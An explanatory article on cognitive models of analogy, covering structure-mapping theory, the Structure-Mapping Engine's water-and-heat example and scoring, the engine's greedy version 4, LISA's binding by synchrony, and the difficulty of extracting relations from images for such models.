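# Structure-mapping and relational comparison models of analogy, and the problem of extracting relations from images

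## What analogy models need and what an image supplies

An analogy is a similarity between two situations in the relations among their parts, whether or not the parts are alike. Since the 1980s, cognitive scientists have written computer models of how people find analogies. Most of these models start with a description of each situation that a researcher has written in symbols, whereas a person can often start with a picture. *Relation extraction* is the problem of getting statements about relations from a picture, or from any other input that doesn't state them explicitly.

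People can solve some analogies without practice. Asked where a tree's knee would be, a person might sensibly point to the lower trunk. To do this, they have to know that the knee is below the stomach and above the feet on a body, decide which end of the tree corresponds to the feet, and pick a spot that preserves this order. A knot in the bark up among the branches would be the wrong answer, even if it looked more like a kneecap than anything else on the tree.

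In *Children's Performance on a Spatial Analogies Task* (1977), the psychologist Dedre Gentner asked ten preschoolers, ten first-graders and ten college students to place six body parts on drawings of trees. Some trees were upright, some sideways and some upside down, so a correct answer depended on the tree's orientation rather than the page's. Gentner counted reversals, meaning pairs of parts placed in the wrong vertical order. Every age group averaged fewer than one reversal among the fifteen pairs in each set. The adults did worse than the children only on a different task, placing eyes and a mouth on mountains whose crags already looked a little like eyes and mouths, sometimes in misleading positions. The adults used some detail in the drawing for 59 of their 60 placements, compared with 7 of 60 for the preschoolers. Gentner left open whether the adults were distracted or attempting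 something more artistic.

### Attributes, relations and roles

A few years later Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, worked out a vocabulary for such comparisons, using the old comparison of the hydrogen atom to the solar system. The solar system is the *source*, the familiar situation (Gentner's own word was "base"). The atom is the *target*, the situation that someone is trying to understand through it. An *attribute* is a property of one object, such as yellow(sun). A *relation* links two or more things: attracts(sun, planet), revolves-around(planet, sun). A *higher-order relation* takes whole statements as its arguments, as in

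cause(attracts(sun, planet), revolves-around(planet, sun)),

which states that the planet goes round because the sun pulls on it. The *mapping* is the set of correspondences between the two situations, here sun to nucleus and planet to electron. With the mapping in place, statements about the source carry over by substitution. Someone who knows only that the nucleus attracts the electron can infer that the electron revolves around it, and why.

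The order of a relation's arguments matters. Revolves-around(planet, sun) is true and revolves-around(sun, planet) is false, though both have the same objects and relation. Hafri, Bonner and colleagues (2024) give an everyday example in *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup*, contrasting a cat on a mat with a mat on a cat. *Role binding* is keeping track of which object fills which role. A *structured representation* keeps the objects, relations and role bindings explicit and separate. This separation makes it possible to replace "planet" with "electron" and leave the rest of the statement unchanged.

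Not everything about the sun carries over to the nucleus. Gentner's rules are to discard attributes, to try to keep relations, and, when choosing among relations, to keep those that belong to a connected system. She called this last preference *systematicity*, and one contrast brings it out well. The sun is more massive than the planet and also hotter than the planet. The two statements have the same form, yet people carry over the first and ignore the second. Mass belongs with attraction, distance and motion in a single set of constraints,

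$$F = \frac{G\,m_p m_s}{R^2} = m_p a_p = m_s a_s,$$

where $m_p$ and $m_s$ are the masses of planet and sun, $a_p$ and $a_s$ their accelerations, $R$ the distance between them and $G$ the gravitational constant. Weaken the attraction and the distance grows; make the planet the heavier body and the sun would circle the planet. Temperature appears nowhere in the system. Gentner did not suppose that people know the equations, only that they have some sense of which facts hang together. The Structure-Mapping Engine, a program from the 1980s, turned these rules into a working procedure.

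The distinction between attributes and relations also separates analogy from plain resemblance. "A sunflower looks like the sun" rests on shared attributes with no shared relations, and Gentner called it a mere appearance match. Another star system shares both attributes and relations with ours, so the comparison is a literal similarity. The atom shares relations with the solar system but almost no attributes, so that comparison is an analogy. Gentner saw a continuum between literal similarity and analogy, and Gentner and Markman (1997) later argued in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity* that people use the same alignment process for both, although what matches is different.

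Children seem to make relational matches later, at least with material less familiar than knees and trees. Gentner (1995) reports that when asked what "a tape recorder is like a camera" means, six-year-olds tended to answer that both are metal and black, while nine-year-olds and adults said things like both can record something for later. The older group was responding to *relational similarity*, the similarity between relations rather than between objects. A good test of analogy has to separate the two, so that the answer with the most similar objects is wrong.

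### From pixels to an embedding

To a program, a picture is a grid of numbers. Each cell, or pixel, holds a brightness value, commonly between 0 for black and 255 for white, and a colour picture has three such grids, one each for red, green and blue. A greyscale photograph 800 pixels wide and 600 high contains 480,000 numbers. If it shows a phone in a basket, no single number represents the phone, the basket or the relation *in*, which is present only in how the numbers are arranged. A drawing of a square above a circle and one of the same circle above the same square can contain exactly the same values in different cells. Moving the basket and phone slightly to the left changes thousands of values but not the relation.

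People recognize the relation in such a photograph very quickly. Hafri and colleagues photographed eleven pairs of household objects, each pair once with one object in the other and once with one on the other. Volunteers saw the pictures at about one per second and pressed a key whenever a particular target appeared, such as the phone in the basket. The instructions never mentioned relations. The volunteers were accurate overall, but when the target was the phone in the basket, they mistook a knife in a cup for it more often than a marker on a garbage can, although neither picture contained a phone or a basket. The effect survived follow-up experiments that controlled for simpler features of the images. Hafri and colleagues conclude that vision itself represents relations apart from the objects that fill the roles. Their evidence covers only containment and support, and may not extend to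 relations like causing or orbiting. But if they are right even about those two, a person looking at a picture already has something close to a structured representation before deliberate reasoning begins, whereas a program has 480,000 numbers.

The standard tool for extracting information from pixel values has been the *convolutional network*. It slides a kernel, a small grid of weights, across the picture. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. For example, a three-by-three kernel might have −1s in the top row, 0s in the middle and 1s at the bottom. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, the sum is 3 over a patch with a black top row and a white bottom row, 0 over an evenly lit patch, and −3 over white above black. The kernel therefore detects horizontal edges. The sums form a new grid, which the next layer of kernels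 processes in the same way. In the typical case that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe, the first layer responds to edges, the next to particular arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects and then to whole objects. Engineers do not design these features, because training sets the weights.

At the top, the network condenses its grids into one list of numbers, called an *embedding*. In *Visual Analogy*, Ichien, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a network that turns a close-up of part of a car into a list of 512 numbers. Embeddings are useful for judging resemblance because pictures with similar content tend to get similar lists. But they are not structured representations, because the format doesn't reserve one place for a relation and others for the objects that fill its roles. Experiments are needed to determine whether the list preserves a relation in a form that a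 matching program could use.

### Two problem formats, and how a solver can cheat

Much of the testing uses one of two formats. One is the *four-term analogy*, which has the form "A is to B as C is to what?" If arm is to body as branch is to what, the answer is "tree", because an arm is an extended part of a body, as a branch is of a tree. The terms can also be pictures, with several candidates for the last one.

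*Raven's matrices*, a test of abstract reasoning that psychologists have used since the 1930s, show a grid of figures with one cell missing and a set of options for filling it. Suppose the top row of a three-by-three grid has one, two and three black circles, the middle row has one, two and three grey circles, and the bottom row has one white circle, two white circles and a blank. *A Cognitively-Inspired Neural Architecture for Visual Abstract Reasoning* (2023) treats such items as analogies because solvers compare rows with one another, or columns, or both. Here a solver can find the answer, three white circles, by comparing the rows, where the count rises by one and the shade stays the same, or the columns, where the shade lightens and the count stays the same.

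A researcher can train a network on such problems directly. The network takes in the pixels of a problem and its options and produces an answer, and a training procedure then adjusts every weight, from the first kernels to the last layer, in the direction that would have reduced the error. This is *end-to-end training*. The researcher doesn't specify which relation a problem depends on. The training takes a great many problems. Two computer-generated collections in the style of Raven's test contain 1.42 million and 70,000. People who sit the real test get little more than general instructions. Ichien, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Two Computational Approaches to Visual Analogy* that the test is only interesting as a measure of how someone handles novel information if the person has not practised extensively on similar items.

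A solver that practices on that scale can also learn a *shortcut*, a way of getting right answers without the reasoning the task was meant to require. In the arm-and-branch problem, a solver could ignore "arm" and "body", return the word that most often goes with "branch", and still answer "tree". If most problems in a collection have this flaw, training will reward the shortcut, and new problems from the same collection will not expose it because they have the flaw too.

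So it matters how the test differs from the training. Usually the training and test problems are random draws from one source. A harder test uses material withheld from training, such as certain shapes or rules. Ichien and colleagues call this out-of-distribution testing, and they distinguish it from out-of-task testing, where the model must do something it was not trained to do. In their examples from vision, one model trained only on fully visible objects could still classify partly hidden ones, and another, trained to classify, could also estimate where the hidden part of an object's outline ran.

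The same worry has come up with language models. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, recounts that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, did well on a battery of analogy problems, but that a later comparison found GPT-3 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, substantially worse than people on similar problems that were not in their training data. Such a drop doesn't prove that the solver used a shortcut. With pictures especially, a network might compare relations well but fail to pick them out of unfamiliar images.

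### Why the two kinds of model were hard to compare

The classic matching programs need no training on analogy problems, but they do need *hand-coded input*, a description of each problem written by a researcher rather than computed from raw data. Webb, Fu and colleagues (2022) note in *Zero-shot visual reasoning through probabilistic analogical mapping* that cognitive work on analogy has generally relied on such input. One exception is DORA, a model that learns relations from examples. It started from lists of features that the modeller had made up, but according to *Individual Differences in Relational Learning and Analogical Reasoning*, its developers later extended it to pixel images.

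Someone who hand-codes the solar system for an analogy with the atom does part of the work of finding the analogy before the program runs, by writing down the masses, the attraction and the causal link between sun and planet and leaving out the comets and moons. Wording also affects how people use analogies. Hashemi and Tubau (2025), in *The effect of spatial structures on analogical problem solving*, gave 128 students a story about soldiers who converge on a fortress in small groups, then a medical problem whose solution is to aim many weak rays at one tumour. Half the students read a version without the two passages that place the fortress in the middle of the territory with roads radiating from it. Very few in either group made the connection unprompted. After a hint that the earlier task was relevant, 20 of the 64 who had read the full version solved the problem, against 9 of the other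 64, although both groups had understood the story equally well.

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter argued in 1992 that building the description cannot in principle be separated from making the analogy. If they are right, hand-coded models would be a poor guide to human reasoning. Ichien and colleagues remark that the early advocates of this view themselves relied on hand-coded toy problems. Networks trained end to end realise the view much more fully, because a single training process shapes both the perception and the answer.

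End-to-end networks had been scored on images after training on very large numbers of similar ones, while matching programs had produced mappings, some of them impressive, from statements that a person had prepared. Ichien and colleagues write that it was difficult to compare the two on the same training and test data because most matching programs could not take an image as input. If a matching program scored higher, it might have reasoned better, or it might only have benefited from a person having already interpreted the image. Giving the networks hand-coded statements would remove perception from the test. Putting a vision system in front of the matching program keeps perception in, but a wrong answer may then come from either the vision system or the matching program. Ichien and colleagues took the second approach and made a set of car pictures that trained networks, a part-matching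 model and human volunteers could all work from.

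## The Structure-Mapping Engine

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, describe a program they began in 1986 to simulate Gentner's theory, and give enough detail for others to rebuild it. The program handles only the mapping stage of analogy. They left the earlier stage of finding a useful source in memory, and the later one of checking whether an inference is true, to other programs. Their program takes written descriptions of the source and the target, works out the possible mappings between them, scores each mapping and lists the inferences it supports.

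In their running example, taken from physics teaching, water flows through a pipe from a large beaker to a small vial, and heat flows along a metal bar from a cup of warm coffee to an ice cube. The learner knows more about water than about heat, so water flow is the source and heat flow the target.

### The constraints on a mapping

Gentner's preferences for relations and for connected systems concern what should carry over from source to target. A program also needs rules for which correspondences can belong to the same mapping, and structure-mapping theory has two. *One-to-one correspondence* means that each item in the source pairs with at most one item in the target, and vice versa. *Parallel connectivity* means that if two statements correspond, their arguments must also correspond, position by position. A mapping that meets both requirements is *structurally consistent*.

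Gentner and Forbus (2025), in an overview in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, illustrate both constraints with a short analogy: "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." Matching the two chasing statements forces Fido to match the second Fluffy, because both are chasers, and the first Fluffy to match Squeaky, because both are chased. The first Fluffy then can't also match the second, although they match perfectly as objects.

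Relations must also match identically, so *chase* pairs only with *chase*. *Functions*, which are expressions such as pressure(beaker) that take an object and return a quantity, are exempt. Relations and attributes are true or false of things, whereas a function refers to a thing, in this case the beaker's pressure. An analogy can freely match one object with a different one, and Falkenhainer and colleagues let functions match in the same way. Pressure may therefore correspond to temperature, provided that some larger match requires it.

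### The water and heat descriptions

These are the statements that the program received, in lightly tidied notation:

| Water flow (source) | Heat flow (target) |
|---|---|
| flow(beaker, vial, water, pipe) | flow(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) |
| greater(pressure(beaker), pressure(vial)) | greater(temperature(coffee), temperature(ice cube)) |
| cause(greater(pressure(beaker), pressure(vial)), flow(beaker, vial, water, pipe)) | |
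| greater(diameter(beaker), diameter(vial)) | |
| liquid(water) | liquid(coffee) |
| flat-top(water) | flat-top(coffee) |

The four positions in *flow* stand for the source, the destination, the substance and the path. The target has no *cause* statement, so the learner knows that the coffee is hotter than the ice cube and that heat flows between them, but not that the temperature difference causes the flow.

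### Local matches

The program begins by pairing every source statement with every target statement that has the same relation or attribute at its head. This produces five pairs. The *flow*, *liquid* and *flat-top* statements form one pair each, and the target's single *greater* statement pairs with both of the source's, one about pressure and the other about diameter. The source's *cause* statement has no match in the target.

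The engine then proposes matches between the arguments of each of these pairs. From the two *greater* pairs, it matches pressure(beaker) and diameter(beaker) with temperature(coffee), and pressure(vial) and diameter(vial) with temperature(ice cube). The arguments of those pairs give beaker with coffee and vial with ice cube. *Flow* gives the same two object pairs, and adds water with heat and pipe with bar. *Liquid* and *flat-top* both give water with coffee. That makes 14 local matches in total, which Falkenhainer and colleagues call match hypotheses.

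At this stage the program allows matches that contradict one another, but it has already avoided a lot of work. Four objects on each side allow sixteen possible pairings, and the program has created only five, because it pairs two objects only when it has paired statements about them. It never pairs the beaker with the ice cube, for example, because no paired statements connect them.

The water–coffee match appears because Falkenhainer and colleagues ran this example with their literal-similarity rules, which let attributes match on their own. Their analogy rules match an attribute only if it belongs to a larger matching structure, and neither *liquid* nor *flat-top* does here.

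### From local matches to three mappings

Next, the consistency filter works out which object pairs each local match requires, including those required by its arguments at every level, and which other matches therefore can't share a mapping with it. The *flow* match requires four object pairs, including water with heat and the beaker with coffee. The *liquid* and *flat-top* matches pair water with coffee, so they can't join *flow*. The pressure and diameter matches also exclude each other, because the single temperature comparison in the target can't correspond to both. The program discards any match whose arguments fail to pair up, along with everything that depends on it.

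The remaining matches fall into clusters, each made of one top-level match and everything beneath it. Later papers call these clusters *kernels*, and here there are five: *pressure*, *diameter*, *flow*, *liquid* and *flat-top*. The program merges the kernels into global mappings in two rounds. It first joins consistent kernels whose source statements sit under the same top-level source statement. The pressure comparison and the flow are both arguments of *cause*, so those two kernels join. It then joins any others that are compatible, which unites *liquid* with *flat-top*. *Diameter* would be compatible with *flow* alone, but *flow* is now joined to *pressure*, so *diameter* stays separate.

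| Mapping | Object correspondences | Score |
|---|---|---|
| pressure to temperature, with flow | beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube, water–heat, pipe–bar | 5.99 |
| diameter to temperature | beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube | 3.94 |
| liquid and flat-top | water–coffee | 2.44 |

### Where the scores come from

Every local match starts with some evidence of its own. Two statements with the same relation get 0.5, for instance, and the program adds 0.3 if they are equally deep and 0.4 if their arguments look matchable. Separate pieces of evidence combine by multiplying the doubts, so the *flow* match ends up with

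$$1 - (1-0.5)(1-0.3)(1-0.4) = 0.79.$$

The *greater* matches get 0.65. Each match then passes 80% of its score down to the matches between its arguments, which is how the program implements systematicity. Pipe–bar receives 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.632 from *flow* and nothing else. Beaker–coffee receives the same 0.632 from *flow*, plus 0.57 each from the pressure and diameter matches, which stand at 0.712. Its total is

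$$1 - (1-0.632)(1-0.57)^2 \approx 0.93.$$

A beaker has little in common with a cup of coffee, but the pair scores highest of all because the two objects play corresponding roles in so many matched relations.

The score of a whole mapping is just the sum over its matches. For the pressure mapping that is 0.65 for the comparison, 0.712 twice for the functions, 0.79 for the flow, 0.93 twice for beaker–coffee and vial–ice cube, and 0.632 twice for water–heat and pipe–bar, or 5.99. (The text layer of at least one scanned copy of the paper has 6.99, but the parts don't add up to that.)

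On its own, the diameter comparison scores 3.94, the same as the pressure comparison. If the diameter kernel could have merged with *flow*, it would also have reached 5.99 and tied for first place. Pressure wins because *cause* links it to the flow and doesn't link diameter to anything. In this example, then, the higher-order relation affects the result during merging. It passes no evidence down because it has no match in the target.

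Diameter can matter in other analogies, though. Falkenhainer and colleagues imagine a lesson about a metal ball bearing and a marble that have equal mass but different specific heats. Diameter should enter that mapping because it affects how much a container holds, and capacity corresponds to specific heat.

### The inference

For each mapping the program looks for source statements that are unmatched themselves but have matched statements among their arguments. The pressure mapping has one, the *cause* statement. Substituting the corresponding items gives

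cause(greater(temperature(coffee), temperature(ice cube)), flow(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar)),

or in words, the heat flows because the coffee is hotter than the ice cube. This is a *candidate inference*. The other two mappings yield none. Nor does the pressure mapping produce the claim that the coffee has a larger diameter than the ice cube, because the diameter comparison doesn't connect to anything in that mapping.

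Sometimes an inference needs an object that the target lacks. If the *flow* statement had been missing from the heat description, the program would have supplied it, with placeholders meaning roughly "something like water" and "something like a pipe". *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) gives the historical example of caloric, a substance that scientists conjectured when they reasoned about heat as if it were water. Caloric doesn't exist, and other candidate inferences can also be false. The program's only safeguard is to reject an inference that reverses a statement already in the target, such as one that makes the planet heavier than the sun when the target says it is lighter.

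For the analogy between the solar system and the atom, the program gave a score of 6.03 to the mapping based on mass and attraction. A mapping that paired the same objects but matched the sun's greater temperature to the nucleus's greater mass scored 4.04. This ranking matches Gentner's judgement that heat should be left out of the analogy, though the program had no information about physics beyond the statements in the two descriptions.

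To test how much these results depend on relations having to match identically, Falkenhainer and colleagues dropped that requirement and reran the water and heat example, letting any statement match any other. The number of local matches rose from 14 to 74, and the number of mappings rose from three to 26. Four mappings tied for first place, two built on pressure and two on diameter. The program also proposed that the liquidness of the coffee is greater than the diameter of the ice cube. So one-to-one correspondence and parallel connectivity are not enough on their own, and the program's results depend heavily on the requirement that relations match in meaning.

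The numerical weights seem to matter less. They affect how the 1989 program ranks mappings but not which mappings it builds, and in preliminary trials the ranking was not very sensitive to their exact values. Falkenhainer and colleagues did not carry out a full sensitivity analysis.

### What each step costs, and version 4

If each description has *n* objects and statements in total, comparing every source statement with every target statement takes on the order of *n*² steps. In practice, the number of local matches stayed below about 5*n*, and finding conflicting matches took between *n* and *n*² steps on typical problems. Scoring took 70 to 80% of the running time, but only because of a bookkeeping system the program did not need. Most examples still finished in a few seconds.

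Merging took the most computation. In the worst case, the number of combinations the 1989 program had to consider grew like *n*!, which is about 3.6 million for ten items and over two billion billion for twenty. The worst case arises when descriptions are flat, meaning long lists of unconnected statements that reuse the same few relations. Deep, well-connected descriptions yield few kernels, which merge quickly. In one problem from PHINEAS, a program that used the engine to learn about physical processes, giving the descriptions more structure cut the run from 53 minutes to 34 seconds.

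*The SME algorithm, version 4*, by Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, describes in full a later version that replaced the exhaustive merge with a greedy one. The program sorts the kernels by score, starts with the best, and works down the list, adding each kernel that is consistent with those already chosen. To get a rival mapping, it starts again from the best unused kernel. As before, kernels under the same top-level source statement merge first, which helps inferences form. By default, the program returns at most three mappings and ignores any rival that scores below 80% of the best. The algorithm's worst-case running time is now on the order of *n*² log *n*, because of merging. Finding inferences takes about *n*, and no other step exceeds *n*².

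The greedy merge, unlike the exhaustive one, is not guaranteed to find the best mapping. On 56 analogies from the engine's library, an early form of the greedy merge found the same best mapping as the exhaustive one in 52. Forbus and colleagues also report an independent test from 2013 by Grootswagers, whose own greedy program agreed with an exhaustive search on 87.5% of artificially generated pairs and 99.89% of pairs of encoded plays. The method goes wrong when many large kernels exclude one another, so that a series of early choices must all be right. It could also fail when one large kernel excludes many small ones that would together outweigh it, though Forbus and colleagues had not seen this happen in natural descriptions.

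Version 4 also corrects the scoring. In the 1989 program, the beaker–coffee match received evidence from both the pressure match and the diameter match, which could never appear in the same mapping. Version 4 counts evidence only from parent matches that are consistent with each other. It also removes the maximum score of 1 for each match, because many matches lower in the structure had reached it in large descriptions. It no longer has separate rules for analogy and literal similarity. Separate rules implied that people know what kind of comparison they are making before they make it. The program now tries to match everything, and the outcome determines whether the comparison counts as an analogy, a literal similarity or a surface resemblance. Gentner and Forbus take the water and heat example through the current three stages and arrive at the same mapping and inference.

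Several of the other changes were meant for large problems. The program can extend a mapping as new information arrives, without starting over. A task can require a particular correspondence, as when a teacher has said that the greenhouse glass stands for the atmosphere. Very common relations, such as *and* or the equals sign, no longer start a match, though they can still be part of a larger one. Without this last change, a set of thermodynamics problems would have produced nearly three times as many local matches. The program can also relax the requirement that matched relations be identical. Under an option called minimal ascension, two different relations may match if the match is needed for a larger structure and both relations fall under a close common category. For example, Fido racing around after Fluffy can match Mary repeatedly texting Fred, since both are cases of pursuing.

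Forbus and colleagues ran the engine with these changes on 5,843 comparisons from five earlier modelling projects. In the physics problems, whose descriptions contained 87 relations on average, the number of kernels averaged 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. The average was 15% for the geometric puzzles, but their descriptions were small.

### Do people prefer systematic matches?

*Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping* (Clement and Gentner, 1991) provides the most direct evidence on systematicity. People read pairs of analogous scenarios and judged two shared facts, one isolated and the other part of a larger system of matching facts. The isolated fact corresponds to diameter in the earlier example, and the connected fact to pressure. As the theory predicts, people favoured the connected fact as part of the analogy. They also relied on facts tied to the shared system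 when predicting something new about the target.

Researchers compared people with the program using a series of stories named after Karla, a hawk in the first one. A hunter shoots at Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. She offers him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In the analogous story, a country called Zerdia survives a missile attack by its neighbour, sells the neighbour the computers it wanted and wins a promise of peace. In the lookalike story, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who kills her with them. People first read a large set of stories. In a later session they read the related ones, tried to recall the originals, and rated how soundly one story supported conclusions about the other. They rated the analogies as sounder than the lookalikes, but were more likely to recall a story when they read its lookalike.

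Falkenhainer and colleagues encoded five such sets of three stories. Using its analogy rules, the program scored the country story's match to Karla's at 22.4 and the eagle story's at 16.8. Using rules that count only surface features, it scored the eagle story higher, at 7.7 to the country story's 6.4. The surface rankings agreed with people's recall across all five sets, and the analogy scores agreed quite well with their ratings of soundness. Falkenhainer and colleagues point out that they didn't really simulate recall, because the program never searched a memory and only measured the surface overlap they believed was behind recall.

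Karla's story has a long causal chain and only a few characters, so the relational matches outnumber the object matches. Gentner and Kurtz (2006), in *Relations, Objects, and the Composition of Analogies*, identify this as a weakness and try to remove it by using pairs of single sentences, in which one relation competes with one object. In three studies, people still judged whether a pair was analogous mainly by the relation, so relations count for more than objects even one against one. People also accepted relations with related but not synonymous meanings, though they took longer to do so, which supports relaxing the identity requirement. Because the pairs are single sentences, the studies provide little evidence about whether *systems* of relations count for more than isolated ones.

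People do notice matching objects. Gentner and Kurtz describe an experiment by Markman and Gentner in which people saw one picture of a man repairing a robot and another of a robot repairing a car, and said what in the second picture went with the robot in the first. About 65% chose the other robot. Among people who had first rated how similar the pictures were, only 30% did, and the other 70% chose the car, which was the thing being repaired. Comparing the pictures seems to make the shared relation more prominent, which is roughly what a matcher does when it uses relations to determine which objects correspond.

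In *Systematicity and Surface Similarity in the Development of Analogy*, Gentner and Toupin (1986) had children aged five to seven and eight to ten act out a story, then act it out again with new characters. An explicit causal structure helped the older children with difficult character substitutions but did not help the younger ones. Either the younger children lacked the relevant knowledge or they matched differently, and these explanations are hard to separate in experiments with children. The engine lets researchers change the descriptions and the matching rules independently, and Falkenhainer and colleagues planned to use it to study this question.

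The program matches symmetrically at first and carries inferences from source to target only at the end, and some evidence fits this order. In an experiment by Wolff and Gentner, described by Gentner and Forbus, people judged under a deadline whether statements made sense. At half a second they found strongly one-directional metaphors such as "some salesmen are bulldozers" as comprehensible backwards as forwards, though they already rejected scrambled sentences. By 1.6 seconds they clearly preferred the forward version. LISA and some other models pick out a structure in one situation and then project it onto the other, which fits the half-second result less well.

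### The input

The identity requirement makes the program sensitive to the wording of a description. Suppose the target had contained *hotter-than(coffee, ice cube)* in place of the comparison between two temperatures. The meaning would be the same to a reader, but *hotter-than* has no identical relation in the source, so *pressure* would have nothing to match. *Flow* would still match *flow*, and the program would carry over the whole cause, concluding that heat flows because the *pressure* of the coffee is greater than that of the ice cube. The match between the Karla stories depends on a similar choice of wording. The hunter accepts a gift of feathers and the hostile country buys computers, but the encoders wrote *obtain* for both.

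Falkenhainer and colleagues knew about the risk of fitting the descriptions to the result. They used one vocabulary across their examples and also tested descriptions generated by other programs, one of which produced fewer spurious mappings between water and heat than many hand-written ones. Forbus and colleagues call this risk *tailorability* and think that independently generated input is by far the best remedy. According to Gentner and Forbus, the engine's input was mostly hand-coded in early work, but in the past two decades it has come mostly from other systems, including one that computes spatial relations from drawings.

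The 1989 paper includes a drawing of the beaker, the vial, the coffee and the ice cube, but only for the reader. The program worked from the statements in the table, all of which Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner had typed in.

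## LISA and DORA: relations bound by timing in a network

The Structure-Mapping Engine determines who fills which role from the order of a relation's arguments. In loves(John, Mary), the lover comes first and the beloved second. A neural network has no such ordered list, only units with varying levels of activity and connections through which active units excite or inhibit others. If the units for John, Mary, lover and beloved are all active at once, the pattern is the same whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John.

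One solution is to have a separate unit for each combination of person and role: John-as-lover, John-as-beloved, Mary-as-lover and Mary-as-beloved. Hummel and Holyoak (1997) point out in *Distributed Representations of Structure* that "John loves Mary" then activates John-as-lover and Mary-as-beloved, while "Mary loves John" activates the other two units. The network therefore represents the two statements as having nothing in common, although they involve the same people and the same relation. More sophisticated codes spread each combination over many units, but the better such a code keeps different bindings apart, the less similarity it preserves between them.

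Hummel and Holyoak's model, LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies), uses the same units for John whatever his role, and marks his role by timing. To represent "John loves Mary", the units for John fire together with those for lover, and the units for Mary fire together with those for beloved at other moments. This is called *binding by synchrony*. Neuroscientists had recorded synchronised firing in the visual systems of cats and monkeys, though its role in binding was controversial. Hummel and Holyoak left open whether the brain uses synchrony or some other marker. They claimed only that the marker must be independent of how active a unit is, and that a brain can use only a few different markers at a time. Modellers call LISA a *symbolic-connectionist* model because it is a network ("connectionist") that operates on structured representations ("symbolic").

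### From features to statements

LISA's bottom layer consists of *semantic units*, which represent features. John might have *human*, *adult* and *male*, and Mary *human*, *adult* and *female*. Roles have features too. The lover role might have *actor*, *emotion-1*, *positive-1* and *strong-1*, and the beloved role *patient*, *emotion-2*, *positive-2* and *strong-2*, where the numbers distinguish the features of the two roles. This layer contains all the meaning in the model. The labels are for human readers, and the program uses only the connections.

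The next layer has one unit for each object and one for each role, all connected to their features. Above that, a separate unit joins each role to its filler, with one for John+lover and another for Mary+beloved. At the top, a proposition unit joins these pairs into a whole statement. A statement can itself fill a role. In "Sam knows that John loves Mary", the proposition unit for "John loves Mary" takes the place of an object unit.

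The joining units are combination units of the kind that Hummel and Holyoak criticised, but the model uses them only to store statements in long-term memory. When a statement becomes active, its joining units recreate the right timing in the lower layers, where John has the same unit and features in any role. An active proposition unit excites both of its joining units, which inhibit each other, and random noise determines which one becomes more active. If it is John+lover, that unit activates John and lover, and through them their features. After roughly 25 milliseconds an inhibitory unit shuts it down and Mary+beloved becomes active. The two alternate while the statement stays active.

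LISA can express only one level of nesting at a time. To represent "Sam knows that John loves Mary," it alternates Sam+knower with a pair in which "John loves Mary" acts as a single item and does not activate its own parts. It represents the inner statement as John+lover and Mary+beloved at a separate time.

### One mapping, step by step

LISA maps one situation, the *driver*, onto another, the *recipient*. The target usually drives at first, because a new problem has to call up an old one from memory, but the two can swap. Suppose the driver contains "John loves Mary" and "Mary gave John flowers". The recipient contains "Bill likes Susan", "Peter fears Beth", "Susan gave Bill candy" and "Beth gave Peter a watch". Flowers, let us assume, have as many features in common with a watch as with candy. The pairs might fire in this order:

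| Moment | Fires in the driver | Responds most strongly in the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | John + lover | Bill + liker |
| 2 | Mary + beloved | Susan + liked |
| | *mapping connections change* | |
| 3 | Mary + giver | Susan + giver |
| 4 | John + receiver | Bill + receiver |
| 5 | flowers + gift | candy + gift |

At moment 1, John's features excite Bill and Peter equally, and Susan and Beth less. But *emotion-1* and *positive-1* both excite liker, while only *emotion-1* excites fearer, so liker becomes more active and suppresses fearer. The unit joining Bill to liker then gets more input than the unit joining Peter to fearer, and it passes activity back down to Bill. John therefore corresponds to Bill, though he resembles Peter just as much.

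The model records the result in *mapping connections*, which run between units of the same kind in the two situations and start at zero. A counter on each connection rises while its two units are active together and falls when one is active without the other. The model then uses the counters to update the strengths of the connections. When one connection grows, its rivals weaken, which pushes the mapping towards one-to-one. Counting only the people, if the connection from John to Bill grows by 0.6, John's connections to Susan, Peter and Beth lose 0.2 each. Mary's connection to Bill, the only other one leading to him, loses 0.6.

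On features alone, "Mary gave John flowers" fits both giving statements equally well. But through these connections Mary now excites Susan directly and John excites Bill, so the statement about Susan's gift becomes the better match, and flowers map to candy. If the network had processed the giving statement first, the two matches would have stayed tied.

### How many bindings fit at once

If each pair has to fire at a separate time, only a limited number fit into one cycle before the first has to fire again. Hummel and Holyoak estimate from recordings of animals' visual systems that four to six pairs fit, and they take this to be the capacity of human working memory for role bindings. "John loves Mary" uses two pairs and "Mary gave John flowers" uses three. With room for five pairs, the model can hold both statements before it changes any connections. With room for three, it has to take them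 one at a time, and with room for two, it can't reliably represent the second statement at all.

The limit matters when a mapping depends on more than one statement. In one simulation, the driver contained the statements that Abe is taller than Bill and Bill is taller than Charles, and the recipient contained the statements that communism is left of socialism and socialism is left of capitalism. The people and the political systems shared no features, and the two relations shared one in four of their features. When LISA processed one statement at a time, it did not reliably match Abe to communism, Bill to socialism and Charles to capitalism. When it processed both statements together, it found all three matches consistently.

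Hummel and Holyoak used the same idea to model an experiment by Halford and Wilson with children aged four to six. The children learned that certain shapes meant certain moves of a toy truck between four houses at the corners of a square. They then met new shapes and new coloured houses with the same pattern. When the two moves were clockwise and counterclockwise, almost all the children succeeded. They could solve this version one move at a time, because it didn't matter which new shape stood for which direction. When the moves were clockwise and diagonal, they were no longer interchangeable, and the five- and six-year-olds did significantly better than the four-year-olds. LISA showed the same interaction when Hummel and Holyoak varied whether it could hold one statement or two at the start. They made the task as easy as possible in other respects, by ordering the statements favourably and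 putting one house in its place beforehand. The simulation supports memory capacity as one possible cause of the age difference, but Hummel and Holyoak leave open what makes the capacity grow.

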